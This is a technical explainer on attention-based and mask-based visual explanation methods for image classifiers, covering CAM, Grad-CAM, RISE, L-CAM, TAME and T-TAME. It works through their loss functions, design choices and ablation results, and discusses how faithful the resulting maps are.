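# Attention-based visual explanations for image and video classifiers: how they are learned and how faithful they are

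## What an explanation map is, and what it means for one to be faithful

An explanation map, or saliency map, is a grid of values that indicate how much each region of an image mattered to the score an image classifier computed for one class. Software usually draws the grid over the image as a heat map, with high values in red. The classifier is a neural network that scores a picture for every class on a fixed list. For ImageNet, a photograph collection widely used in this field, the list has 1,000 classes, including "Siamese cat" and "soup bowl". The class with the highest score is the predicted class, whether or not it is correct.

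People want explanation maps because a trained network outputs an answer without the reasons for it. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the answers are mostly right, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from reading those weights about why the network classified a particular photograph as "soup bowl". An explanation map leaves out almost all of the computation and indicates only where in the image the decisive evidence was, and even that is surprisingly hard to verify.

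### From pixels to feature maps and tokens

A convolutional neural network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps, and the grids become coarser and the patterns more complex. *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism* (Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2022) gives the sizes for two standard networks. From an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, and that of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell therefore corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in VGG-16 and 32 × 32 in ResNet-50, but its value depends on a wider area because every layer also draws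 on neighbouring cells.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches and feeds them to a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, as if each patch were a word. An image of height H and width W, with patches P pixels on a side, gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with P = 16 gives 196. The network turns each patch into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base-size model, and adds information about the patch's position. It also puts a class token, which belongs to no patch, in front of the others. The layers then pass information between all 197 tokens, and a final layer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

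The transformer has a flat table of 197 rows instead of the convolutional network's three-dimensional block of numbers (height, width, feature map). Making a map from this table requires setting aside the class token and putting the other 196 rows back into their 14 × 14 arrangement.

### Three ways to make a map

Class activation mapping is the simplest method, and most of the others descend from it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks whose last steps are very plain: add up each feature map over all its cells, multiply each total by a weight that belongs to the class, and add the results to get the class score. The weights come from the network's own output layer. The map for a class is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, taken cell by cell:

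M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + w₃f₃(x, y) + …

In a toy network with three feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, one map responds to brown ovals, one to striped shirts and one to grass. Real feature maps are seldom so tidy. For the class "rugby ball", the maps' weights are 0.5, 2 and 1, respectively.

| Cell | Ovals (weight 0.5) | Shirts (weight 2) | Grass (weight 1) | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
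| Top left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The bottom left cell, for instance, gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The four map values add up to 12.5. This equals the class score, since the feature maps total 1, 3 and 6, and 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 12.5. The method divides the score among the cells by changing only the order of the additions. The top right cell, which contains the ball, supplied 4% of the score for "rugby ball".

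Each class has its own weights and so gets its own map. In one photograph from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. To lay a map over the photograph, one enlarges it to the size of the image. This can mislead, because the division of the score is exact only for the cells of the last layer, and each of those cells also depends on pixels outside its own block.

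Class activation mapping needs a network with that plain ending. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction by getting the weights from gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score would change if the value in one cell of a feature map rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all cells of a feature map and uses the average as that feature map's weight. It then forms the weighted sum as before and sets negative values to zero to keep only what raises the score. In the toy network, every cell of the oval map has a gradient of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 and Grad-CAM returns the same map as class activation mapping. In a network with several further layers before the output, the gradients hold only for small changes around the given image, so the map is an approximation and its values may not add up to the score.

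*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs no access to the inside of the network. It makes a mask by drawing a random 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image, and shifting it by a random number of pixels. It then darkens the image wherever the mask is low, records the classifier's score, and repeats the process with new masks, using 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. A pixel's value is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. If the score for "rugby ball" averages 0.6 over masks that show the pitch and 0.3 over masks that show the ball, the map marks the pitch as more important than the ball. A single map takes thousands of runs of the classifier, and Petsiuk and colleagues concede that the maps are sometimes still noisy.

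### Two things called attention

A vision transformer uses attention to compute its answer. In each layer, self-attention gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights computed anew for each image. The base-size model has 12 layers with 12 parallel sets of weights in each, so one photograph produces 144 tables of 197 × 197 attention weights. To get a single attention map, someone has to pick one table or combine several. Some convolutional classifiers also contain attention. *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) describes designs in which a small module computes a mask and multiplies the feature maps by it before the final layer, so that some regions affect the answer more than others.

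Gkartzonika and colleagues use "attention" in a different sense, for a module that is added to an already trained classifier to explain it, called an explainer. Their method, L-CAM, freezes the classifier's weights and trains a small attention module on its last feature maps to output a map for the predicted class. The classifier's predictions don't depend on the module and would be the same without it. Much of the appeal of an explainer is speed, since once trained it produces a map in one run of the network, whereas RISE needs thousands. T-TAME, a later explainer, also works on vision transformers.

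L-CAM, Grad-CAM and RISE are post hoc methods, meaning they explain a classifier that has already been trained. A built-in explanation comes from a part that was in the classifier during training. Class activation mapping falls between the two. To use it on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers with the plain ending and train the network further, and its error rate on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The resulting maps explain the altered network and are not evidence about the original VGG. Similarly, Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2024), in *T-TAME*, decline to compare their explainer with two built-in attention methods because those methods explain a different classifier, one that learned its task together with the attention.

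A built-in map can be inaccurate even though the classifier really did use the weights it shows. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as a post hoc method. The paper is about language systems, but the argument also applies to image and video classifiers. A transformer's map may be inaccurate because, by the last layer, the token that began as the patch in the top left corner has taken in information from the whole image. A large weight on that token therefore need not mean that the top left corner mattered.

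### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, defines a faithful map more concretely as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and a map can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse.

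A classifier might learn "rugby ball" from photographs of matches. Nearly all of them show players and a pitch, which are much bigger than the ball, so the network can get the class right from the shirts and the grass while hardly using the ball. Gkartzonika and colleagues found signs of this in VGG-16. A faithful map of such a classifier highlights the players and the pitch and leaves the ball dim, as in the toy example above. Most people would think it a bad map and prefer one that traced the outline of the ball, even though that map would be wrong about the classifier. Anybody who trusted the outline map would not expect the classifier to fail on a ball lying on a kitchen table.

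Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The search results turned out to be skewed by gender, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on a test set of new images that they describe as more balanced. A map highlighting the stethoscope would have been more plausible, but it would have given no one a reason to look for the fault.

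This is why overlap with the object is a poor measure of faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier answers "car" partly because of the road, a map that includes the road is correct, but scoring it against a box around the car counts the road as a mistake. Gomez and Mouchère add that the score also depends on how good the classifier is, so a faithful map of a poor classifier scores low. Researchers still score maps this way. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) opens with a network that might recognise polar bears by the snow around them, then reports how well its own maps locate objects. We can't tell from this score whether the method is faithful, though it may well be.

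An explanation has to cover the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, so explainers such as L-CAM train on the predicted class rather than the true label.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could take in, so any map leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that one should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, since a single counterexample disproves any claim of perfect faithfulness. They also point out that every heat map rests on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. If a classifier responds to a ball only when there is grass underneath it, separate values for the ball and the grass can't fully capture that.

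### Sufficient regions and necessary regions

"The regions the classifier used" can mean two things. A region is sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) traces both ideas to earlier logic-based work on classifiers, where a set of inputs is sufficient if it makes all the other inputs irrelevant.

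A region of a photograph can be sufficient for a classifier's answer without being necessary for it. Dabkowski and Gal searched a picture of several seals for the smallest region that still gave a confident answer, and found one containing part of one face and some whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was more than 90% confident of "seal". The smallest region whose removal prevented a confident answer was much larger, because it had to include the evidence from all the seals. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simpler example, an image with two dogs. Either dog is enough for the answer "dog", so neither is necessary. A map that marks only one of them passes a test of sufficiency but fails a test of necessity.

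Both examples follow the same rule. If showing more of the image never weakens the prediction, a region whose removal destroys the prediction must overlap every sufficient region, since otherwise a sufficient region would remain intact. The more spare evidence an image contains, the more the two kinds of region differ. The amount of spare evidence also depends on the classifier. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, divided images into their sufficient and necessary parts and found different patterns for different models.

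In the rugby example, the pitch and players may well be sufficient for the classifier's decision, and the ball may well not be necessary. A map that gives each region a single value doesn't distinguish sufficiency from necessity, so two maps of the same decision can differ without either being wrong.

### Why nobody can check a map directly

We cannot test a map's faithfulness by comparing it with the regions the classifier really used, because no list of those regions exists. Training rewards correct answers regardless of which parts of the image the network gets them from, so even the people who built it do not know beforehand which parts it will use. Human judges can rate a map's plausibility but not its faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one.

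Covering part of the image and measuring how the score changes does not solve the problem, because the classifier is then scoring a different picture, which may contain new evidence. Dabkowski and Gal note that a patch of plain green may count as grass and raise the score for "giraffe", and Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval cut-out on a blank background may be classified as "balloon". Selvaraju and colleagues used covering as their reference when they tested the faithfulness of Grad-CAM. They hid patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the results with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for class activation mapping, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that traces gradients back to single pixels. They concluded that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method. That may be true, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and covering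 also only estimates what mattered to the classifier.

All the evidence on faithfulness is indirect in this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, puts the difficulty in general terms: nobody can observe the decision process directly, and the stand-ins for it rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For maps of images and video the main stand-ins are these:

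- Theory works out what a training objective rewards, and whether an unfaithful map could score just as well.
- Masking tests, such as Average Drop, Increase in Confidence and ROAD, hide or keep regions according to the map and measure the change in the classifier's output.
- Comparisons across classifiers show whether a method that does well on one architecture also does well on another.
- Randomization tests replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones, after which a map that depended on those weights ought to change.
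- Planted-evidence experiments train a classifier on images with a known cue in them, so that for once the experimenter has a good idea where the map should point.
- Case findings use maps to form a suspicion about a classifier, which further images can then bear out or refute.
- User studies measure whether people predict or judge a classifier better with its maps than without, which shows that the maps are useful but, as Jacovi and Goldberg caution, does not show that they are faithful.
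- Tests on video apply the same checks to frames as well as to regions within a frame.

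## Training an attention module on a frozen classifier

There are no correct maps to train an explainer on, because nobody has a list of the regions the classifier used. L-CAM, TAME and T-TAME, three explainers from the same research group, use the classifier's output for training instead. The explainer produces a map that is used to darken part of the photograph, and the classifier scores the result. An optimiser then adjusts the explainer's weights so that the classifier keeps its original answer while as little of the photograph as possible stays bright.

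### L-CAM

Gkartzonika and colleagues attached their module to the classifier's last convolutional layer. Each class c has a list of weights, one for each feature map in that layer, plus one extra number, the bias b. The map for the class is

M_c(x, y) = σ(w_c1 f₁(x, y) + w_c2 f₂(x, y) + … + w_cK f_K(x, y) + b_c)

where K is the number of feature maps and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so the result can serve as a mask.

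Apart from the bias and the sigmoid, this is the formula of class activation mapping. But L-CAM learns the weights instead of copying them from the output layer, so it also works on an unaltered VGG-16. In the toy network with the rugby photograph, the weighted sums for the four cells were 4, 0.5, 5 and 3. If L-CAM learned the same weights and a bias of −3, the sums would become 1, −2.5, 2 and 0. The sigmoid would turn them into 0.73, 0.08, 0.88 and 0.50, so the cell with the ball, at 0.08, would be almost dark.

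For 1,000 classes the module has 513,000 trainable numbers on VGG-16 and 2,049,000 on ResNet-50, which is small for a neural network.

L-CAM comes in two variants, which differ in what the map darkens during training. L-CAM-Img enlarges the map of the predicted class to the size of the image I and multiplies the two, pixel by pixel:

I′ = I ⊙ up(M_c)

The classifier then processes I′ from the beginning. L-CAM-Fm multiplies the feature maps instead, and only the classifier's remaining layers have to run again:

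f_k′ = f_k ⊙ M_c, for every k from 1 to K

L-CAM-Fm takes less compute to train, but its mask hides less than it appears to. Each feature-map cell also depends on pixels outside its own block, so a cell that the mask keeps may contain evidence from a neighbour that the mask hides. L-CAM-Img removes the pixels themselves, but the classifier then has to score partly blackened images, which it was not trained on. The later papers compare their methods only with L-CAM-Img.

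Training minimizes a loss that combines the classifier's error on the masked input with penalties for bright maps and for ragged ones. Gkartzonika and colleagues took both penalties from Dabkowski and Gal. TAME and T-TAME keep this loss almost unchanged. The *L-CAM* code repository also includes versions without the penalties, and a version for VGG-16 that uses the coarser 7 × 7 feature maps after the last pooling layer.

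### TAME's three branches

A classifier's last layer has the most abstract features and the coarsest grid. Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2023), in *TAME*, argued that this layer may not capture all the information the network extracts from the image, and built a module that uses features from three layers. T-TAME adapts the same module to transformers. The steps on ResNet-50 are as follows.

1. The photograph passes through ResNet-50 as usual. The module takes a copy of the output of each of the last three stages: 512 feature maps of 28 × 28 cells, 1,024 of 14 × 14, and 2,048 of 7 × 7.
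2. Each of these blocks of numbers enters its own branch, which begins with a 1 × 1 convolution. At every cell, this replaces the 512 numbers (or 1,024, or 2,048) with equally many weighted sums of them. It doesn't mix neighbouring cells.
3. Batch normalization rescales each resulting feature map so that its average and spread stay steady from one batch of training images to the next.
4. A skip connection adds the branch's original input back on, so the convolution only has to learn a correction to it. A ReLU then sets negative values to zero.
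5. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in new cells by averaging between old ones, enlarges the two coarser blocks to 28 × 28.
6. The fusion module stacks the three blocks, which gives 3,584 numbers at each of the 784 cells. A second 1 × 1 convolution turns them into 1,000 numbers, one per class, and a sigmoid squeezes these into the range from 0 to 1.

The module outputs 1,000 maps of 28 × 28 cells. Each training step enlarges the predicted class's map into a mask of 224 × 224 pixels, multiplies the image by this mask and runs the result through ResNet-50 a second time. The gradient of the loss passes back through the frozen classifier and the mask to the module, and the optimiser updates only the module's weights.

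The last step of the module is the same as in L-CAM, but with 3,584 weights per class instead of 2,048. The interpolation can't add detail, so the deepest 2,048 feature maps still contribute only 7 × 7 information spread over a finer grid. Only the 512 feature maps from the earliest of the three stages can provide separate information about each of the 784 cells.

A 1 × 1 convolution with as many outputs as inputs needs the square of that number in weights. The three branches on ResNet-50 therefore need 512² = 262,144, 1,024² = 1,048,576 and 2,048² = 4,194,304 weights, about 5.5 million together. The fusion step needs 3,584 × 1,000, or about 3.6 million. The same arithmetic for all three classifiers in the T-TAME paper, leaving out biases and the few thousand numbers in batch normalization, gives this:

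| Classifier | Feature maps per layer | Map size | Branch weights | Fusion weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 256, 512, 512 | 28 × 28 | 589,824 | 1,280,000 | 1.9 million |
| ResNet-50 | 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 28 × 28 | 5,505,024 | 3,584,000 | 9.1 million |
| ViT-B-16 | 768, 768, 768 | 14 × 14 | 1,769,472 | 2,304,000 | 4.1 million |

ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and its explainer is over a third of that size. An explainer that large could in principle learn patterns that have nothing to do with the classifier.

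In *P-TAME*, a paper on a later explainer that needs no access to the classifier's layers, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025) also examined how much each layer contributes to T-TAME's maps. They found 57.08% of the total trained fusion weight in the last stage of ResNet-50 and 28.61% in the stage before, and concluded that deeper layers contribute more. But these percentages almost exactly match each stage's share of the 3,584 feature maps, which is 57.14% (2,048 maps) for the last stage and 28.57% for the one before. The average weight is therefore about the same for every layer, so I don't take the percentages as evidence of which layer has the better information.

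 The figures are what equal weights for every feature map would produce.

The fusion step also grows with the number of classes. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a design that avoids this. It takes features from four blocks of DINOv3, a large frozen vision transformer, and gives its trained decoder the class as a learned vector of 1,024 numbers. The decoder then outputs a map for only that class.

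### Fitting the module to a transformer

The branches need grid-shaped input, so for T-TAME Ntrougkas and colleagues put an adapter in front of them. For each of the transformer's last three encoder blocks, the adapter drops the class token and rearranges the other 196 tokens into 768 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. All three grids are the same size, so the interpolation leaves them unchanged and the final map stays at 14 × 14.

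Transformers also differ in how T-TAME masks the image. Before an image enters a classifier, software standardizes it: it subtracts the average value of each colour channel over ImageNet and divides by the standard deviation. For red, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average μ is 0.485 and the standard deviation s is 0.229. For a mask value E and a pixel value I, the two orders are

- convolutional networks, mask first: (E·I − μ) / s
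- transformers, standardize first: E·(I − μ) / s

The two formulas agree where the mask is 1. Where it is 0, the first formula gives −0.485 / 0.229 = −2.12, the value of a black pixel, and the second gives 0, the value of a pixel of average colour. The second formula is the same as standardizing E·I + (1 − E)·μ, a blend of the image with a flat brownish grey. T-TAME therefore fades hidden regions to black for convolutional networks and to grey for transformers.

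The T-TAME paper notes that any masked image is out of distribution for the classifier, and that convolutional networks tolerate such inputs less well than transformers. For convolutional networks, it keeps the usual order of masking before standardizing, which is meant to disturb the input statistics as little as possible. Standardizing first leaves some regions intact but changes the statistics of the whole image. The paper argues that this suits a transformer, which combines local detail with a view of the entire picture. This argument is rather loose, and an experiment in which Ntrougkas and colleagues swapped the two orders provides better support.

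Average Drop is the average percentage by which the classifier's confidence falls when the map masks the image. At the 50% setting, only the half of the pixels with the highest map values stays visible. The swap raised Average Drop at 50% from 27.88% to 73.56% on ResNet-50 and from 36.50% to 41.38% on VGG-16. On the transformer it rose only slightly, from 23.64% to 25.49%, though the share of images with increased confidence improved slightly, from 40.40% to 41.6%.

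The masking order matters a lot for ResNet-50 and hardly at all for the transformer. The swap presumably affected the test images as well as the training. If so, some of the drop in ResNet-50's score comes from the network's reaction to grey filling, and the maps themselves may not be that much worse. A change of filler colour can move a score by 46 percentage points, far more than the differences between most competing methods.

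### The loss, term by term

TAME's loss is a weighted sum of three terms, with weights that Ntrougkas and colleagues chose by experiment:

Loss = 1.5 × cross-entropy + 2 × area + 0.01 × smoothness

T-TAME groups the last two terms differently, but its weights multiply out to the same values, and it uses them for all three classifiers.

Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the classifier's confidence in its original answer once the mask is on. This loss is 0 only at full confidence, so training pushes p towards 1 even if the classifier was unsure about the unmasked photograph. If the classifier was only 60% sure of "soup bowl", a mask that leaves it 60% sure has a higher loss than one that makes it 95% sure. The explainer therefore learns to find the regions that make the classifier most confident in its answer, which isn't quite the same as reproducing an unsure decision.

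Training with cross-entropy alone would not produce useful explanations, since a mask of ones everywhere leaves the image, and therefore the classifier's answer, unchanged. Some masks do slightly better because hiding a distracting background can raise the classifier's confidence, but the all-ones mask is a good solution for every image, and the module can reach it without learning anything about the images. The area term removes this solution by penalizing large masks. It raises each map value to the power 0.3 and averages the results over the map, so it equals 1 for an all-ones mask and 0 for an all-zeros mask.

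Suppose the classifier is 90% sure of the full photograph, 70% sure when it sees only a certain tenth of it, and 0.1% sure when it sees nothing. These confidences are invented, the logarithm is the natural one, and the smoothness term is left out:

| Mask | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Area | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 2.16 |
| One tenth at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
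| All zeros | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | 10.36 |

Without the area term, the all-ones mask would win. With it, the small mask wins in spite of the lower confidence.

The weights also determine how much confidence can be lost in exchange for a smaller bright area. Blacking out another tenth of the image lowers the area term by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which offsets a rise of 0.133 in cross-entropy, equivalent to the confidence falling to 87.5% of its previous value. A region of that size therefore stays bright only if blacking it out would reduce the classifier's confidence by more than an eighth. This threshold depends on the chosen weights rather than on the classifier, and an area weight of 1 would produce larger maps of the same decisions.

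The exponent of 0.3 in the penalty favours maps with a few bright regions over uniformly faint ones. Suppose one map has the value 0.1 in every cell, and another has 1 in a tenth of its cells and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.1, but the penalty is 0.1^0.3, or about 0.50, for the uniform map and 0.10 for the concentrated one. With an exponent of 1, the penalties would be equal. The low exponent also discourages intermediate values, because lowering a cell from 1 to 0.5 only reduces its penalty from 1 to 0.81. A value of 0.5 in a trained map therefore shouldn't be read as "half as important as a value of 1".

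The smoothness term adds up the squared differences between each cell and its neighbours to the right and below, so it penalises a scattered map more than a compact one. T-TAME's formula divides this sum by twice the number of cells. Even a checkerboard of ones and zeros, the most ragged map possible, then scores no more than 1 and adds only 0.01 to the loss, while its area adds 1. If the trained models follow the printed formula, this term cannot have had much influence. The maps are probably smooth more because of the coarse feature maps and the interpolation than because of this term. The T-TAME paper attributes overly smooth results on ResNet-50 to low-resolution feature maps.

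### Maps for classes the classifier did not choose

T-TAME applies the area and smoothness terms to the map of each image's predicted class and to the maps of B − 1 other classes picked at random, where B is the number of training images in the batch. Cross-entropy involves only the predicted class, so for the other classes a black map gives the lowest loss. Ntrougkas and colleagues include these classes so that the module learns to produce different maps for different classes.

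Without this addition, the weights for "goldfish" would be trained only on photographs that the classifier labels as goldfish. They might then highlight whatever is in the foreground, so the goldfish map of a rugby match would highlight the players. With a batch size of 64, each class's map has to preserve the classifier's answer on about 1,300 images per pass through ImageNet, and only has to be dark on about 80,000 others.

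The maps for unchosen classes therefore have a weaker basis. If a photograph contains a dog and a football and the classifier predicts "dog", training never tests whether the football map would preserve the score for "football". When training draws "football" at random, it pushes the map towards black even if a football is present. The module can still produce a useful football map by extrapolating from other photographs, from which it has learned what makes the classifier predict "football".

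The random classes also affect the map for the predicted class. T-TAME averages the area term over all B maps, so the map that masks the image accounts for only 1/B of it. With a batch of 64, blacking out another tenth of the image lowers the loss by 0.003 instead of 0.2, enough to offset a drop in confidence of about 0.2% instead of 12.5%. The formula as printed therefore favours maps that leave large areas bright, although the branches have shared weights, so darkening the other maps may darken this one too. Ntrougkas and colleagues observe that T-TAME's maps for the transformer are brighter over larger areas than those of other methods, and take this as a sign that the transformer uses the whole image. They may be right, but a loss that penalises area so lightly would produce the same effect.

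### From training to use

After training, T-TAME replaces the sigmoid with min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, so every map runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Ntrougkas and colleagues do this to compare their maps fairly with those of other methods, which use the same scaling. They keep the sigmoid for training because min-max scaling has very noisy gradients.

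Switching from a sigmoid in training to min-max scaling in use keeps the order of the cells but changes their values. Suppose the module computes −4, −2, 0 and 2 for four cells. The sigmoid turns these into 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, while min-max scaling turns them into 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The second cell is nearly black in the training mask, but the user sees it at a third of full brightness.

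Min-max scaling also hides how strong a map is. If the module computes −8, −7.5, −7 and −6.5 for another class, the sigmoid makes all four cells almost black, which is how the module marks a class with no support in the image. Min-max scaling of the same four values gives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 again. The two heat maps then look identical, although one class has clear evidence in the image and the other has none. The values before scaling show this difference, so they are better for comparing T-TAME's maps across classes.

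A trained explainer runs the classifier only once per map, but the attention module adds noticeable computation. On ResNet-50, its fusion step takes about 2.8 billion multiplications (3,584 × 1,000 × 784) to produce maps for all 1,000 classes, compared with roughly four billion for ResNet-50 itself. Producing a map for only the predicted class takes a thousandth as many fusion multiplications.

Training the attention module takes far more computation than using it. ImageNet's training set has 1,281,167 photographs, and each goes through the classifier twice per epoch, once whole and once masked. TAME trained for eight epochs and kept the model from the best one. The eight epochs took about 20 million forward passes, plus 10 million backward passes through the classifier to compute how the mask should change. RISE needs no training, but it takes 8,000 forward passes for every map on ResNet-50.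 If a backward pass counts as one forward pass, TAME takes less total computation than RISE after about 3,800 maps on ResNet-50, or about 7,700 on VGG-16, where RISE needs 4,000 passes per map.

Training an explainer soon saves computation overall for a service that explains thousands of decisions a day, but RISE is the better choice for a researcher with only fifty photographs. Grad-CAM needs no training and only one forward and one backward pass, so a trained explainer is worth using instead only if it produces better maps.

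Gkartzonika and colleagues needed between 7 and 25 epochs to train L-CAM, while T-TAME was tried with one to eight for each classifier. An explainer must be trained separately for each classifier, and again if the classifier's weights change. The published procedure also uses the classifier's original training images, which someone who has downloaded a trained network may not have.

### Which parts of the design matter

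Ntrougkas and colleagues removed parts of the module one at a time and measured Average Drop (lower is better) on 2,000 test images. At the 100% setting, they masked each image with the whole map. At the 15% setting, they kept only the pixels in the top 15% of the map visible.

| Version | VGG-16, 100% | VGG-16, 15% | ResNet-50, 100% | ResNet-50, 15% | ViT-B-16, 100% | ViT-B-16, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
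| Full module, three layers | 9.33 | 73.29 | 7.81 | 78.58 | 8.19 | 72.89 |
| Two layers | 10.72 | 71.94 | 9.48 | 77.95 | 9.23 | 73.69 |
| One layer | 12.10 | 74.19 | 11.32 | 79.59 | 9.88 | 72.97 |
| No skip connection | 10.09 | 74.85 | 5.70 | 89.32 | 10.16 | 73.00 |
| No skip connection or batch normalization | 5.92 | 74.58 | 9.29 | 79.81 | 8.91 | 72.98 |

Adding a second layer improves the results on both convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, at every setting. Adding a third improves the 100% figures on both but slightly worsens the 15% figures, which Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute to noise in the earlier layers. Finer maps don't always score better. Taking VGG-16's feature maps just before pooling gives maps of 56 × 56 cells instead of 28 × 28, but it worsened Average Drop at 15% from 73.29% to 77.05%.

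Most of these differences are small, and the table gives only one figure for each version, so some of them may be due to chance. On ResNet-50 at the 15% setting, confidence increased on 4.9% of the images when the module used three layers and on 4.25% when it used two, a difference of 13 images. The full module may also have had an advantage, because Ntrougkas and colleagues used the 15% measures on a separate set of 2,000 images to tune the loss weights and the number of epochs.

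The skip connection on ResNet-50 is the exception. Removing it improves Average Drop at 100% from 7.81% to 5.70%, but worsens it at 15% from 78.58% to 89.32%. This would be expected if the module had drifted towards the all-ones mask, which would get a perfect 0% at 100%. A map that is bright nearly everywhere hides little, so it scores well at 100%, but its brightest pixels don't reliably show what matters most. Ntrougkas and colleagues show a similar effect on VGG-16 in a figure in the TAME paper, where the map from a module with neither the skip connection nor batch normalization is more spread out than the full module's. The area term penalizes the all-ones mask, but evidently the architecture also affects how close training comes to it.

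On the transformer, changes to the module make almost no difference at 15%. Average Drop is 72.97% with one layer and 72.89% with the full three-layer module, and confidence increases on 9.40% of the images with either. This is odd because the one-layer version uses only the 196 patch tokens from the last encoder block. ViT-B-16 computes its class scores from the class token alone, so these patch tokens have no further effect on those scores.

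Those tokens still come from the classifier's weights, and they contain detailed information about what is where in the photograph. The explainer can evidently learn from them which regions the classifier will need, without access to the numbers that go on to produce the score. A T-TAME map is therefore connected to the classifier mainly through the training signal from the masked images, and much less through the layers to which the module is attached.

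## Explainers that see only the image

Some explainers compute a map from the photograph alone. They learn about the classifier only during training, from how its output changes when the map masks the photograph. By contrast, T-TAME's module uses three layers of the classifier it explains, and the masking network in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) takes in the outputs of five blocks of the ResNet-50 it explains.

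Training an image-only explainer requires the classifier's weights, because the gradient of the loss has to pass back through the classifier, although papers on these explainers often call the classifier a black box. They therefore can't be trained on a classifier behind a web service that returns only scores, whereas RISE can explain such a classifier. Their practical advantage is that nobody has to choose layers and fit a module to their shape.

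### Nothing left for the class outside the mask

Dabkowski and Gal built an early explainer of this kind. Until then, the usual way to get such a mask was to search for one separately for each image, which took more than 100 steps and produced masks fitted to the quirks of that image. They trained a network to output the mask directly. Its first half is a frozen ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, and its second half turns those features into a mask of 56 × 56 cells for whichever class the user selects. The loss for one image is

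Loss = λ₁ × raggedness + λ₂ × area − log p + 5 × q^0.3

Here p is the classifier's confidence in the class when only the image region under the bright part of the mask is visible, and q is its confidence when the mask is inverted to show only the rest. L-CAM and TAME have no counterpart to the last term, so they require only that the bright region be sufficient for the prediction. Dabkowski and Gal also require that the rest of the image not support the class.

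Suppose that in the earlier photograph with two dogs, either dog alone gives 90% confidence in "dog", both together give 95%, and the background gives 0.1%. A mask of one dog leaves the other in the remainder, so the last two terms come to 0.11 + 4.84 = 4.95. For a mask of both dogs, they come to 0.05 + 0.63 = 0.68. The larger mask therefore has the lower loss unless the second dog's area adds more than 4.27. Under TAME's loss, marking the second dog would reduce cross-entropy by only 0.05, so the smaller mask would usually have the lower loss.

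Because of the 0.3 exponent, reducing q still lowers the loss noticeably when q is already small. Lowering q from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss by 0.94, as much as lowering it from 100% to 50%. But an all-ones mask still satisfies both confidence terms, so the area penalty is still needed. The paper gives weights of 10 for raggedness and 0.001 for area, which would barely penalize an all-ones mask. The published masks are tight, so the paper may have swapped the two numbers.

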